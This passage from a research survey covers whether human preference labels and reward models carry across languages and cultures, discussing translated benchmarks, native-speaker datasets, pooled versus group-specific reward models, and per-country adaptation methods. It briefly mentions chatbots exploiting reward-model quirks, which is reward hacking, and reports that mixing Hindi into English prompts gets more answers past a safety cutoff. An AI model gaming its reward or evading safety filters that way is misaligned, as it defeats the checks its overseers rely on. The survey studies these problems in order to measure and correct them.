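Recruitment may hide some differences between countries. Community Alignment's annotators had to read instructions and explain their choices in English. Of the Indian annotators, 69% were male and 74% were under 35. PRISM's participants all spoke English and worked on the same crowdwork site. Young, English-speaking internet users in Italy and India may have more in common than Italians and Indians do in general, which would lead these studies to understate how much of the variation in preferences is between countries.

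Differences in procedure can have the opposite effect. Community Alignment told annotators to follow their personal opinions, while Wang and colleagues gave theirs written guidelines, so comparing Italians from one dataset with Germans from the other would partly compare two sets of instructions.

Community Alignment could be used to estimate, for at least a few features, the missing figure for how much of the variance in people's preferences lies between countries. Its median annotator made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. A researcher could fit a model with both country and person terms to the data from all five languages, and estimate that share for people's liking for paragraphs, for example.

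## What translated preference data and cross-language reward models show

A developer who reuses English preference judgments in another language usually translates the prompt and both answers but keeps the label, the record of which answer won. *MuRating* (2025) applies this method to pairs of documents, to train a model that rates text quality, and writes the assumption behind it as a formula:

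P(A preferred to B in language m) ≈ P(A preferred to B in English).

The assumption that preference judgments survive translation is safer for comparisons than for scores, because if a translation makes both texts equally clumsy, the better one is still better. The assumption fails if the translation damages one text more than the other, or if readers of the other language want something different. Very few studies have asked those readers which text they prefer.

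### What translation adds and removes

Some preference labels can't survive translation. RewardBench, a widely used English test of reward models, has an item that asks for two words that rhyme with "moon". The winning answer is "Soon, Loon", and the losing one includes "Clone". In German the winning words become *bald* and *Seetaucher*, neither of which rhymes with *Mond*. When Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages for *M-RewardBench*, they removed items like this, along with requests to correct English grammar.

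Changes in tone are harder to spot. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to factual errors, a lead annotator read chatbot answers in English machine translation and labeled the praise and disagreement in them. Two native speakers of each language then corrected the labels against the original text. Both German annotators did not count some adjectives as praise, such as *bildhaft* ("vivid") and *praxisnah* ("practical"). The English translation had added compliments that they did not see in the German. Translating from English into German could remove compliments, so an English reader's label would rest partly on praise that the German answer lacks.

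Translation systems preserve style somewhat better with a method designed for it than with an instruction alone. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025), 18 bilingual annotators compared translations produced both ways. They thought the specialized method preserved politeness better 61% of the time and formality better 63% of the time. But they were judging faithfulness to the original, and readers don't always prefer the most faithful wording.

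Machine translation can also give an answer an unfair advantage when a language model is the judge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, had GPT-4o choose between a human-written text and a version of it machine-translated into another language and back. They used 200 items in each of 30 languages and counted only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two texts. GPT-4o showed a much stronger bias toward the machine version in languages with little training data than in those with plenty, where the bias was small. Most of this bias should cancel out if both answers in a pair went through the same translator, but it is a bigger problem when a developer mixes translated answers with ones written in the language.

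### English reward models in other languages

Two papers from 2024 showed that a developer can often skip translating the training data. In one, *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues trained reward models on people's judgments in one language and used them to improve a model's output in another, either by reinforcement learning or by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. They tested summaries in six languages and chatbot replies in three. For the most successful language pairs, human judges preferred the new output to the same model's output before this step more than 70% of the time.

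Sometimes a reward model trained in another language worked better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a model learns to exploit its reward model's quirks, such as higher scores for particular words, and can do this less when those words are in another language. They also tried translating the reward model's training data into the target language first. Averaged over 30 language pairs, the resulting models beat the original model 57.5% of the time, compared with 58.8% when the data was not translated. A language model judged these comparisons and the difference is small, but the result gives no reason to translate the data.

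A win rate above 50% doesn't show that every preference carried over. Suppose an English reward model and readers of another language both give catching the error about the Berlin Wall a weight of 2, but the model gives softness a weight of 0.5 and the readers give it −1. The model would pick the softened correction as the best of the four replies, and the readers would prefer it to a randomly chosen one of the other three 63% of the time. A reward model with the readers' own weights would pick the blunt correction, which would win 85% of the time. The English model looks useful even though it rewards softness, which these readers dislike. Wu and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may judge answers differently across languages when cultural factors matter more.

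In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained reward models on the English original and on each translation, starting from two small language models, and tested them on translations of RewardBench. In all eight comparisons, the model trained on English scored higher on average than the model trained on the test language, by 2.6 to 6 points. The gap was largest for reasoning, where it reached 27 points in Chinese. Their explanation is that training on English preserves more of what the underlying model had learned about other languages than training on those languages does.

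The exception was ordinary chat in Chinese, where the English reward models did 11 to 14 points worse. This gap cannot reflect Chinese readers' preferences, because both kinds of reward model were trained on the same English labels and the test also used English labels.

Newer reward models transfer better. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used one trained on English-only preference data. Two chatbots each wrote 64 answers to every prompt in seven languages. The reward model scored the answers, and the researchers trained each chatbot to favor its best answer over a much weaker one in the same language. One language model judge preferred the trained chatbots to the originals in all seven languages, with win rates from 54% to 66%. A different judge found smaller gains and rated one trained chatbot slightly below its original in English and Danish. The method works as long as the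 reward model ranks answers correctly within each language, even if its scores aren't comparable between languages.

Most prompts in *CroCo* involved coding, reasoning, chat or math, so correctness probably decided many of these comparisons. The results of all three papers therefore fit the hypothesis that people share a preference for correct answers, but they are much weaker evidence about politeness or register. Only Wu and colleagues had people judge the results.

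### Why M-RewardBench can't test the assumption

M-RewardBench is the standard way to check whether a reward model works in languages other than English. It has about 2,870 translated items per language, covering chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets an item right if it picks the translation of the answer that was preferred in English.

Gureja and colleagues translated the dataset with Google Translate. People then checked the translations and removed items with several errors or with concepts specific to English. Gureja and colleagues list the lack of human-written translations among the study's limitations. Later papers disagree about who translated the dataset, and *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly says that professionals translated every language.

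All the reward models tested did worse on the translations than on the English original. Those that write out a verdict lost 3 points on average, and those that only produce scores lost more than 8. Among the ten best models, the average loss was about 2 points for reasoning and about 6 for chat and safety. Using a better translation system raised scores by 1 to 3 points. Reward models have since improved. The one used in *CroCo* reaches 88.2% across the languages, compared with 83.5% for the best model in 2024.

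These scores measure how well a model recovers English choices from translated text. They are a good test if the choices should be the same in every language, but they can't be used to tell whether the choices are the same. If Korean readers would choose the English winner in only 90% of the chat pairs, a reward model that always predicted their choices correctly would score 90%, while one that reproduced the English choices would score 100%.

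Gureja and colleagues showed some native speakers a sample of the translated items, with the two answers in random order, and compared the speakers' choices with the English labels.

| Language | Agreement before refinement | Agreement after refinement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |

This is the closest existing test of whether labels survive translation, and the left-hand figures are more informative. Most disagreements came from safety items where an annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators, and changed the labels to fit what the items were meant to test. They also removed poor items, so the higher figures partly measure how well the cleanup worked.

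The original choices may well have been genuine preferences. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who were reading English, also voted against refusals. In a separate check of 50 items with speakers of Indonesian and Spanish, one disputed item was a question about what happens if someone deliberately takes a lot of sleeping pills. One answer was a refusal to help, and the other was a warning about serious complications and even death. Two readers of the same language could easily disagree about which is better.

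### The same meaning with a different score

Reward models can rank answers well within each language and still score one language higher than another. Zhou and colleagues gave eight judges the same material from RewardBench and M-RewardBench in 23 languages. Four were reward models, and four were chatbots that rated answers from 1 to 5. The chatbots' average ratings differed by up to half a point between languages. Hindi and Hebrew received the highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The reward models followed a similar pattern and scored English lowest. The less common a language was on the web, the higher they tended to score it (rank correlation of −0.81).

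A reward model scored two answers to the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" in English and Ukrainian. In both languages, it correctly gave the higher score to the answer that challenged the question's premise. But the answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter with one cutoff between those scores would block it in English and let it through in Ukrainian. Across the safety items, the model scored the better answer higher 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed the same cutoff.

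Such a shift cancels out when both answers are in the same language, so these results don't contradict the success of English reward models elsewhere. It matters if a developer uses one cutoff for all languages, compares answers in different languages, or trains a chatbot that can earn a higher score by switching languages. A separate cutoff for each language helps, but users can get around it by mixing languages. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English prompts, a language detector labeled 44% of the prompts English, and the share of answers that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

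Zhou and colleagues link the higher scores to the models' uncertainty in less common languages, which explains only part of the pattern. Machine translation could be another cause. The GPT-4o experiment suggests that judges favor machine-translated text in languages with little training data, so they may be rewarding Google Translate's style. English was the only language with no translated text, and the reward models scored it lowest.

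None of this is evidence that Ukrainians tolerate loaded questions more than English speakers do, since no Ukrainian readers took part.

The language of the prompt can also change which of two LLM judges is more generous. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six language models score the same software from 55 tasks, with prompts in eight languages. They ranked the models by how generously they scored, and 7 of the 15 pairs swapped places between languages. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o scored the software 36 points higher than GPT-5.4 did in English, but 11 points lower in Spanish. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's severity in English and assume it holds in Spanish.

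Mahmood and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the part of each judge's average that is peculiar to one language:

correction = judge's average in the language − judge's overall average − language's average over all judges + overall average.

Suppose judge A averages 70 in English and 55 in Spanish, while judge B averages 50 and 65. A's overall average is 62.5, B's is 57.5, and both languages average 60. A's correction in English is 70 − 62.5 − 60 + 60 = 7.5, and subtracting it lowers A's English score to 62.5. The same formula raises A's Spanish score to 62.5 and changes both of B's scores to 57.5. It guarantees that the judges have the same order in both languages.

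The correction can't detect an error that all the judges share. If they all scored Spanish 5 points too low, their Spanish scores would stay that way. The correction could also remove a real difference, for example if B understands Spanish better than A. On items from M-RewardBench, it raised the judges' agreement with the human labels from 68.7% to 76.6%. Those are the English labels, so the judges moved closer to the English choices.

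Separating a scoring error from a real difference in preference requires native readers of each language to choose between the same two answers. If a reward model's ranking changes in Spanish and Spanish readers disagree with the new ranking, the model scored the Spanish answers wrongly. If Spanish readers agree with the new ranking but English readers prefer the original one, the two groups have different preferences, although M-RewardBench would count the model's Spanish choice as a mistake.

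### A benchmark built around cultural knowledge

The Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB) bases its right answers on information about each culture instead of English labels. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made 8,576 sets of answers for ten cultures, each represented by one language. Every set has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. The best model they tested, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 76.5%.

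The questions cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language (mainly idioms). The researchers generated right answers by giving a strong language model reference material about the culture in question, and wrong answers by giving models material that didn't match. For example, the wrong answers to a question about Korean table manners might be based on notes about another country. Human annotators checked samples of 200 sets per culture to confirm that the right answers were appropriate and the wrong ones contained inaccuracies, with over 80% agreement.

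CARB tests whether a reward model can detect cultural errors in an answer. It doesn't test whether the model can predict which of two accurate answers local readers would prefer, such as a blunt or a gentle explanation of Korean table manners. A high score is therefore better evidence of factual knowledge about a culture than of the ability to predict local preferences.

Reward models did best on safety and worst on values, where their results were also the least consistent across cultures. Zhang and colleagues take the safety result as a sign that developers have trained reward models well for safety, but it doesn't show that people in the ten cultures agree about harm. The values questions come from the World Values Survey, where people in the same country often disagree, so an answer that gets a country's majority view wrong could still suit many people there.

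Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models and tested the resulting chatbots on three sets of questions about different cultures. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the chatbots' performance (r² above 0.6). Their M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%, and that relationship was not statistically significant. CARB is therefore the better guide for developers choosing a reward model to improve a chatbot's cultural knowledge. But like CARB, these tests measured cultural knowledge, partly with GPT-4o as the judge, so we don't know whether CARB predicts how much users like the answers.

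The researchers also checked what the reward models were responding to. They took 100 questions each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and altered the answers in four ways. Here is how each change might look for the statement "In Spain, people eat twelve grapes at midnight on New Year's Eve."

| Change | Example | Should the score change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural content | "twelve grapes" becomes "twelve olives" | Yes |
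| Cultural label | "In Spain" disappears | Little |
| Wording | "To mark the New Year in Spain, people eat twelve grapes at midnight." | Little |
| Language of the answer | The sentence appears in another language | Little, according to Zhang and colleagues |

The best reward models reacted strongly to the cultural content and only slightly to the other changes. Weaker models did the reverse, so they could reward an answer for mentioning Spain even if what it said about Spain was wrong. Zhang and colleagues propose a training method, Think-as-Locals, to reduce this reliance on surface features.

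It is doubtful that the language of an answer should count as a surface feature, because someone who asks a question in Spanish normally wants a reply in Spanish. In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues told multilingual annotators to penalize answers in an unexpected language, so the scores of a reward model trained on those judgments should change when the answer's language does.

### Native labels compared with translated ones

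Judgments from native speakers should train better chatbots than translated labels do if translated labels are poor guides to what local readers want. *CARE* provides the most direct comparison. It contains 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and 31,700 answers, most of them written by language models. Native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness, and additional annotators who rated some of the same answers largely agreed with them (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92).

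The researchers trained four small chatbots on these judgments and, separately, on other preference data. One alternative was a translation of UltraFeedback, an English dataset whose labels come from GPT-4. Another was HelpSteer3, in which fluent speakers judged answers in the original language. GPT-4o then scored the chatbots' answers to 150 *CARE* questions per culture from 1 to 10. These are the averages for the Chinese questions:

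| Training data | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 6.49 | 7.29 | 3.78 | 3.53 |
| UltraFeedback (translated, general topics) | 6.38 | 7.55 | 4.16 | 3.31 |
| HelpSteer3 (native, general topics) | 6.13 | 7.00 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| *CARE* (native, cultural topics) | 6.90 | 7.61 | 4.89 | 3.61 |

*CARE* did best for three of the four chatbots. HelpSteer3 also has native judgments, but it did worse than the translated data for the same three, so native labels alone didn't produce the gain. The topic of the questions probably mattered more, and *CARE* had an advantage because the test used the same kind of questions it contains. In Arabic, *CARE* led translated UltraFeedback by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points for three of the chatbots, and for Llama the translated data was very slightly ahead.

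The datasets' annotators also judged different qualities, cultural appropriateness in *CARE* and mainly helpfulness in HelpSteer3. HelpSteer3 leaves out potentially unsafe prompts and answers, so it can't show whether judgments of harm survive translation. UltraFeedback's labels were not human choices even in English. A fair test of translated labels would keep the questions and answers the same and change only who judges them.

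Native speakers also don't know everything about their own culture. Asked whether they could answer *CARE* questions without looking anything up, local participants in the Chinese group said they could answer 96% of those about social norms but only half of those about particular cultural objects and names. For Japanese participants, the figures were 87% and 17%. A native reader's first reaction is good evidence about social norms but may be poor evidence about facts such as which region a dish comes from.

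Other developers have started with native data. For IndoPref (2025), Indonesian speakers wrote many of the prompts from scratch and judged all the answers, which makes the dataset more relevant to Indonesian users. But none of IndoPref, CARE, HelpSteer3 and MENLO had readers of two languages judge the same pair of answers, so they can't show which judgments would have survived translation.

### How to measure label survival

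In the missing experiment, native readers of another language would choose between the answers in a few hundred preference pairs translated from English, without seeing the original labels. English readers would judge the original pairs again under the same instructions.

The result would be hard to interpret without the English readers, because people who share a language also disagree. Suppose 89% of readers in each language would choose answer A. One English reader and one Spanish reader would then make the same choice only about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). So the 80% agreement that Gureja and colleagues found in Spanish before refinement could arise even if the two groups had identical preferences.

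A third group should judge reworded English pairs, since any change of wording can affect a choice. *Lost in Translation* (2026) uses this control in a study of social bias in language models, comparing each model's answer to an English item with its answers to a translation and to an English rewording. For one item, every model leaned strongly toward the stereotype in English, but after translation the preference held in some languages and reversed in others. The subjects were models, so the reversals don't show what human readers would do, but the same design would work with people.

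Suppose English readers reproduce 88% of the original labels, English readers of the reworded pairs reproduce 85%, and Spanish readers reproduce 80%. Spanish readers then reject 20% of the labels. Ordinary disagreement accounts for 12 of those points and rewording for another 3, which leaves 5 for translation and culture together. Detecting the difference between 85% and 80% with 80% probability would take about 900 independent judgments in each group.

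Researchers should also report the rate separately for pairs that differ in correctness, harm, directness or register, because the overall rate would hide the most interesting differences. When a label doesn't hold after translation, native writers can rephrase the translated answers for a new group of readers, as with the Hebrew correction, to check whether the translation was at fault. Researchers should keep the first group's choices in the data even if they look like mistakes.

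The five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues has some of what this requires, because people in every country chose among the same translated replies. One could count how often the most popular reply in the United States was also the most popular in France, Italy, Brazil and India. That would measure how often preference labels survive when replies differ in values, but not when the replies are blunt and softened versions of the same correction.

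## Representing shared and local preferences in one reward model

The simplest way to use native judgments from several groups is to pool them and train a single reward model. This works for preferences that the groups share. Where they disagree, the result depends on whether the model receives information about who is asking.

### Pooling two groups that disagree

Suppose two groups of readers both give correctness a weight of 2. One group, with 60% of the readers, gives directness a weight of 1.5, and the other gives it −1.5. A developer combines their choices without recording who made them.

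On pairs that differ only in correctness, both groups choose the correct answer 88% of the time, so the pooled weight is still 2. On pairs that differ only in directness, the direct answer's share of the choices is

0.6 × sigmoid(1.5) + 0.4 × sigmoid(−1.5) = 0.6 × 0.818 + 0.4 × 0.182 = 0.564.

The Bradley–Terry model turns 56.4% into a weight of about 0.26. That looks like a mild liking for directness, which neither group has.

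If a developer uses this model to pick the best of several answers, even a weight of 0.26 makes every correction direct, so the 40% always get a style they would reject 82% of the time. Reinforcement learning can shift the style less, because it usually penalizes moving away from the original chatbot. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(β × score), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the chatbot was direct half the time before training, it will be direct 56% of the time with a β of 1 and 93% with a β of 10.

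The weight on correctness stays at 2 only if the developer estimates it from pairs with matched phrasing. If the data contain all six pairs of the four Berlin Wall replies equally often, the best single weight on correctness falls to about 1.7. When a blunt reply is paired with a softened one, each group sometimes chooses a wrong answer in its preferred style, and a directness weight of 0.26 can't account for that.

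### What a pooled model ranks highest

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the reader's group "hidden context" because it affects the choice but isn't an input to the reward model. They proved that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that people choose it over the others.

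Halpern and colleagues prove that when the model fits the data as well as possible, it gives the highest score to the answer with the highest average win rate. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, since otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. Answers with higher scores also have higher average predicted win rates.

Strong feelings therefore count for little more than moderate ones. Suppose the 40% dislike directness twice as much, with a weight of −3 instead of −1.5. The average weight is now 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.3, so a developer maximizing average satisfaction would choose the softened reply. But the 40% already chose the softened reply 82% of the time, and doubling their dislike only raises that to 95%. The direct reply still wins, with 51% of the pooled choices.

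Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on all users' pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, although the students who need them lose far more than the others gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that ignoring how strongly people feel can help if a few people have extreme and dangerous preferences. Averaging the estimated weights is also a problem because it would favor groups that choose less erratically.

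The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer offers. Suppose everyone chooses without error, and the direct reply wins 60% of the time against a single softened reply. The developer then adds a second softened reply that everyone likes a little less than the first. The direct reply still beats each of them 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. The better softened reply beats the direct one 40% of the time and the new one 100% of the time, so its average is 70% and it now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind. This could easily happen because language models often produce several near-copies of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but it depends on how one measures closeness.

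Pooling judgments does not cause this damage when the hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. Annotators' mistakes may add noise of this kind, but a disagreement over directness does not, because it makes some readers value the direct answer more and others value it less.

A reward model can fail to learn even a preference that everyone shares. The Borda result assumes that each answer can have its own score, but real reward models compute all scores from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a model using a weighted sum of features can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The model has to fit all the comparisons at once, and the disputed ones can outweigh the unanimous one. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

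### Finding hidden disagreement

If each annotator makes only one choice, a group that is evenly split over directness looks the same as a group that is indifferent to it, however much data is collected. Halpern and colleagues report that two choices per annotator are enough to tell them apart under fairly mild assumptions, because people who choose directness in one pair will tend to choose it again. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, likewise criticize common training methods for treating annotators as uniform and relying on choices between two answers. Developers should at least keep an anonymous identifier for each annotator.

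When that information is missing, a reward model can still estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness judgments and 77% for the harmlessness judgments, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower figure correctly indicated that the combined data lacked something that affected the judgments.

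They then scored each answer by the low end of its range, so that an answer had to be acceptable under both standards. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary pooled reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The cautious scoring lowered that to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness judgments fell from 68% to 66%. For directness, the same approach would favor a moderately phrased correction that neither group strongly dislikes, but it wouldn't identify which readers want which style.

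### When the prompt identifies the group

A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so if the two groups write in different languages, a pooled model can learn a directness weight of 1.5 for prompts in one language and −1.5 for prompts in the other without a separate group label.

For this to work, the judgments in each language have to come from its own readers. Translated English labels would teach the model the English weight in both languages. The developer also needs enough of them, because a model with little data in a language will rely mostly on what it has learned from the others. Statisticians have a standard formula for how far it should do so, which *PEBS* (2026) applies to individual annotators:

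estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × pooled estimate, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true weights between groups, and V is the sampling variance of the group's own estimate. Suppose the pooled weight on directness is 0.3, the estimate from a new language's data is −0.9, and the standard deviation between languages is 0.3. If the new language's estimate has a standard error of 0.6, then ω, the weight it receives, is 0.2 and the combined estimate is 0.06. With 16 times as many judgments, the standard error falls to 0.15, ω rises to 0.8, and the combined estimate becomes −0.66. A neural network doesn't apply this formula explicitly, but the example shows why a few hundred judgments in a new language may have little effect.

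Language models also underuse the prompt's language as a cue to the user's culture. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is. It answered orange, although most pumpkins in Japan are green. When the question mentioned Japan, it answered correctly. Across seven models and four languages other than English, models usually gave the locally correct answer at least 10 percentage points more often when the question was in English and began with a statement such as "I live in Turkey" than when the same question was in the local language. The models' better English may explain part of that gap, but adding a single local word to the question, such as the name of a dish, closed most of it.

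These were chatbots, and a reward model trained on native choices might be more sensitive to the language. Still, the result suggests that developers should test this instead of assuming it.

### English as the hard case

An English prompt could come from Lagos, Delhi, Dublin or Dallas. If people in these places disagree about how direct a response should be, the prompt's language doesn't show which preference applies, so the reward model uses a compromise pooled from all of them.

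That compromise will probably lean American. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that chatbots mostly write American English when the prompt doesn't specify a variety, and often keep much of it when the user asks for British English. The lean extends to norms of behavior. In *The Culture Within* (2026), when three language models wrote their own answers, they matched documented norms 22 to 26 points better for five English-speaking countries than for 70 others. On multiple-choice questions, the largest gap was 11 points, and it nearly disappeared when the prompt supplied both the country and the correct norm. Users outside the five countries therefore have to provide context that Americans can leave out.

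Sometimes the conversation itself reveals the user's cultural background. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote English conversations containing hints such as the name of a French shop, then asked models about the temperature, price or distance in a picture. The best models identified the user's country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two, but they often still answered in the wrong units. Instructing them to work out the user's background before answering largely solved the problem for the bigger models. A reward model for English might need a similar explicit step. Directness would be harder to handle than temperature, though, because countries set official units but don't set a standard for how directly to correct a mistake.

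The developer could also give the reward model the user's country directly. For users who have moved, it matters whether this is their country of birth or of residence. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that PRISM participants' country of birth explained their safety ratings better than their country of residence. However, an app can usually estimate only a user's current location.

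### Separate models and shared weights

Training a separate reward model for each group removes the conflict over directness, but it leaves groups without data with no model, and each model has to learn from scratch that correct answers are better. Dividing the same number of judgments among ten groups makes the standard error of every weight about three times as large, including the weights on which the groups agree.

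A better approach is to learn what everyone shares from all the data and let each group or person depart from it. Reward Basis Decomposition, which Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, writes the reward of user u for answer y to prompt x as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u).

The term e(x, y) is the list of numbers an existing reward model uses to represent the prompt and answer. V combines these numbers into a few directions that act as features. The weights w̄ are the same for everyone, and δ_u is user u's deviation from them. In the pooling example, w̄ would be 2 for correctness and 0.3 for directness. The deviations would be zero on correctness, but on directness they would be 1.2 for the larger group and −1.8 for the smaller one.

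To stop the deviations from simply memorizing each person's choices, training adds a penalty:

λ_pop × ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ × (average over users of ‖V δ_u‖²).

A very large λ_δ shrinks the deviations to zero, which gives a pooled model. If λ_δ is zero, the weights can follow each person's few choices, including the mistakes. At intermediate values, a person's weights differ from the shared weights only where the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the penalty. This is close to the distinction between shared and local preferences, except that fitting the model to the data determines which preferences are shared and which are local.

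Eldagla and colleagues first tried the method on 60 simulated users who often wanted opposite things. In one test, a single set of weights predicted 52% of the held-out choices, and each user's own weights predicted 91%. They then applied it to PRISM and Community Alignment, where the personal deviations didn't help. On Community Alignment, the method predicted about 67% of choices, compared with 64% for the original reward model, but removing every deviation changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For new users, fitting a deviation to five choices was 1.2 points less accurate than using the shared weights alone, though the difference disappeared with more choices.

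When the researchers planted an artificial disagreement in the PRISM data, accuracy on the affected choices rose from 54% to 83%, so the null result wasn't simply due to a weak method. It also agrees with Movva and colleagues' finding that using annotators' own weights improved predictions by only about 1%.

This result is much weaker evidence about differences between languages. Eldagla and colleagues used only the English part of Community Alignment and mostly 200 of its annotators. They also fitted deviations for individuals, whereas a deviation for a language or country can draw on the choices of hundreds of people and is much easier to estimate. The same formula would work with groups in place of users, which would be a more relevant test.

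Eldagla and colleagues also found a formatting error that inflated the accuracy of LoRe, an earlier personalization method. LoRe's published code stored rejected answers with brackets and quotation marks that the chosen answers lacked, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. After they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

### Adapting a global model to one country

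The SCPO method in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) starts from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data and produces a separate version for each country. For each version, it uses the global model's scores to select which of that country's judgments to train on.

The first step, filtering, removes pairs on which the global model already agrees with the local annotator. The second gives each remaining pair a weight in training:

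training weight = min(exp((global score of chosen answer − global score of rejected answer) / β), 1).

With β at 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.22 if the two disagree on it by 1.5 points and 0.05 if they disagree by 3. Oh and colleagues reason that a small disagreement probably reflects a subtle cultural difference, while a very large one is more likely to come from an error or an extreme view.

They tested SCPO on PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, starting from two different global models. These are the average percentages of held-out choices predicted correctly, before tuning of the settings:

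| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (global model) | 58.55 | 62.55 |
| Ordinary training on all of the country's choices | 62.12 | 62.86 |
| Filtering only | 46.87 | 39.11 |
| Weighting only | 61.13 | 63.01 |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.72 | 61.36 |

With Tülu 3, the newer and larger model, the best version scored 63.01, compared with 62.55 for the global model, and beat ordinary training by only 0.15. The researchers included countries with as few as 21 participants and set aside about 15% of participants for testing, so a few people's tastes could account for a gap of that size. With the older OpenAssistant model, the gains over the global model were larger, but ordinary training achieved most of them.

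Filtering alone did worse than guessing, and the pooling example shows why. Local readers with a weight of 2 on correctness choose the correct answer 88% of the time. If the global model also prefers correct answers, filtering removes those choices and leaves the 12% where readers chose the wrong one. The remaining data therefore mixes readers' mistakes with their local preferences, and a model trained on it learns to prefer wrong answers.

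Weighting counteracts this, but it also weakens real differences. Suppose the global model gives directness a weight of 1.5 and local readers give it −1.5. They choose the softened reply 82% of the time, but each of those choices counts only 0.22, for a total of 0.18. They choose the direct reply the other 18% of the time, and those choices count fully. The two sides now balance, so the new model gives directness a weight of zero, as if these readers didn't care about it.

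Under the formula, with enough data and β at 1, weighting alone makes the new model's score difference the sum of the global model's and the local one. If both groups give correctness a weight of 2, the new model gives it 4. Weighting is a sensible safeguard if most departures from the global model are noise, but it will suppress the preferences of a group that really wants the opposite.

All the conversations in this experiment were in English, including those with Mexicans and Israelis, so Oh and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to judgments in Spanish or Hebrew.

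### Judging by a local norm

The methods so far use people's choices to learn how much each feature matters. Another approach has a language model work out what is appropriate in a particular culture and judge the answers by that standard.

Zhang and colleagues, who built CARB to test whether reward models detect cultural errors, also developed Think-as-Locals, a model that writes a list of criteria before choosing between two answers. For a question about Korean table manners, one criterion might be whether the answer mentions waiting for the oldest person to start eating.

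They trained it by reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first is 1 for choosing the right answer and −1 for choosing the wrong one. The second is for useful criteria and depends on how much they raise the probability of the right answer. Nobody checks whether the criteria are true of the culture, so an inaccurate stereotype could earn a reward if it happened to make the right answer more probable.

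On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 62.6% to 78.8%. Zhang and colleagues also retrained RM-R1, an existing model of the same size that generates reasoning before each judgment, on the same data with a comparable setup, and it scored 75.5%. Most of the 16-point improvement could therefore have come from the data and from reasoning in general, with about 3 points due to the new method. The model trained with the new method also became more sensitive to changes in cultural content and less sensitive to rephrasing, which is what a developer would want.

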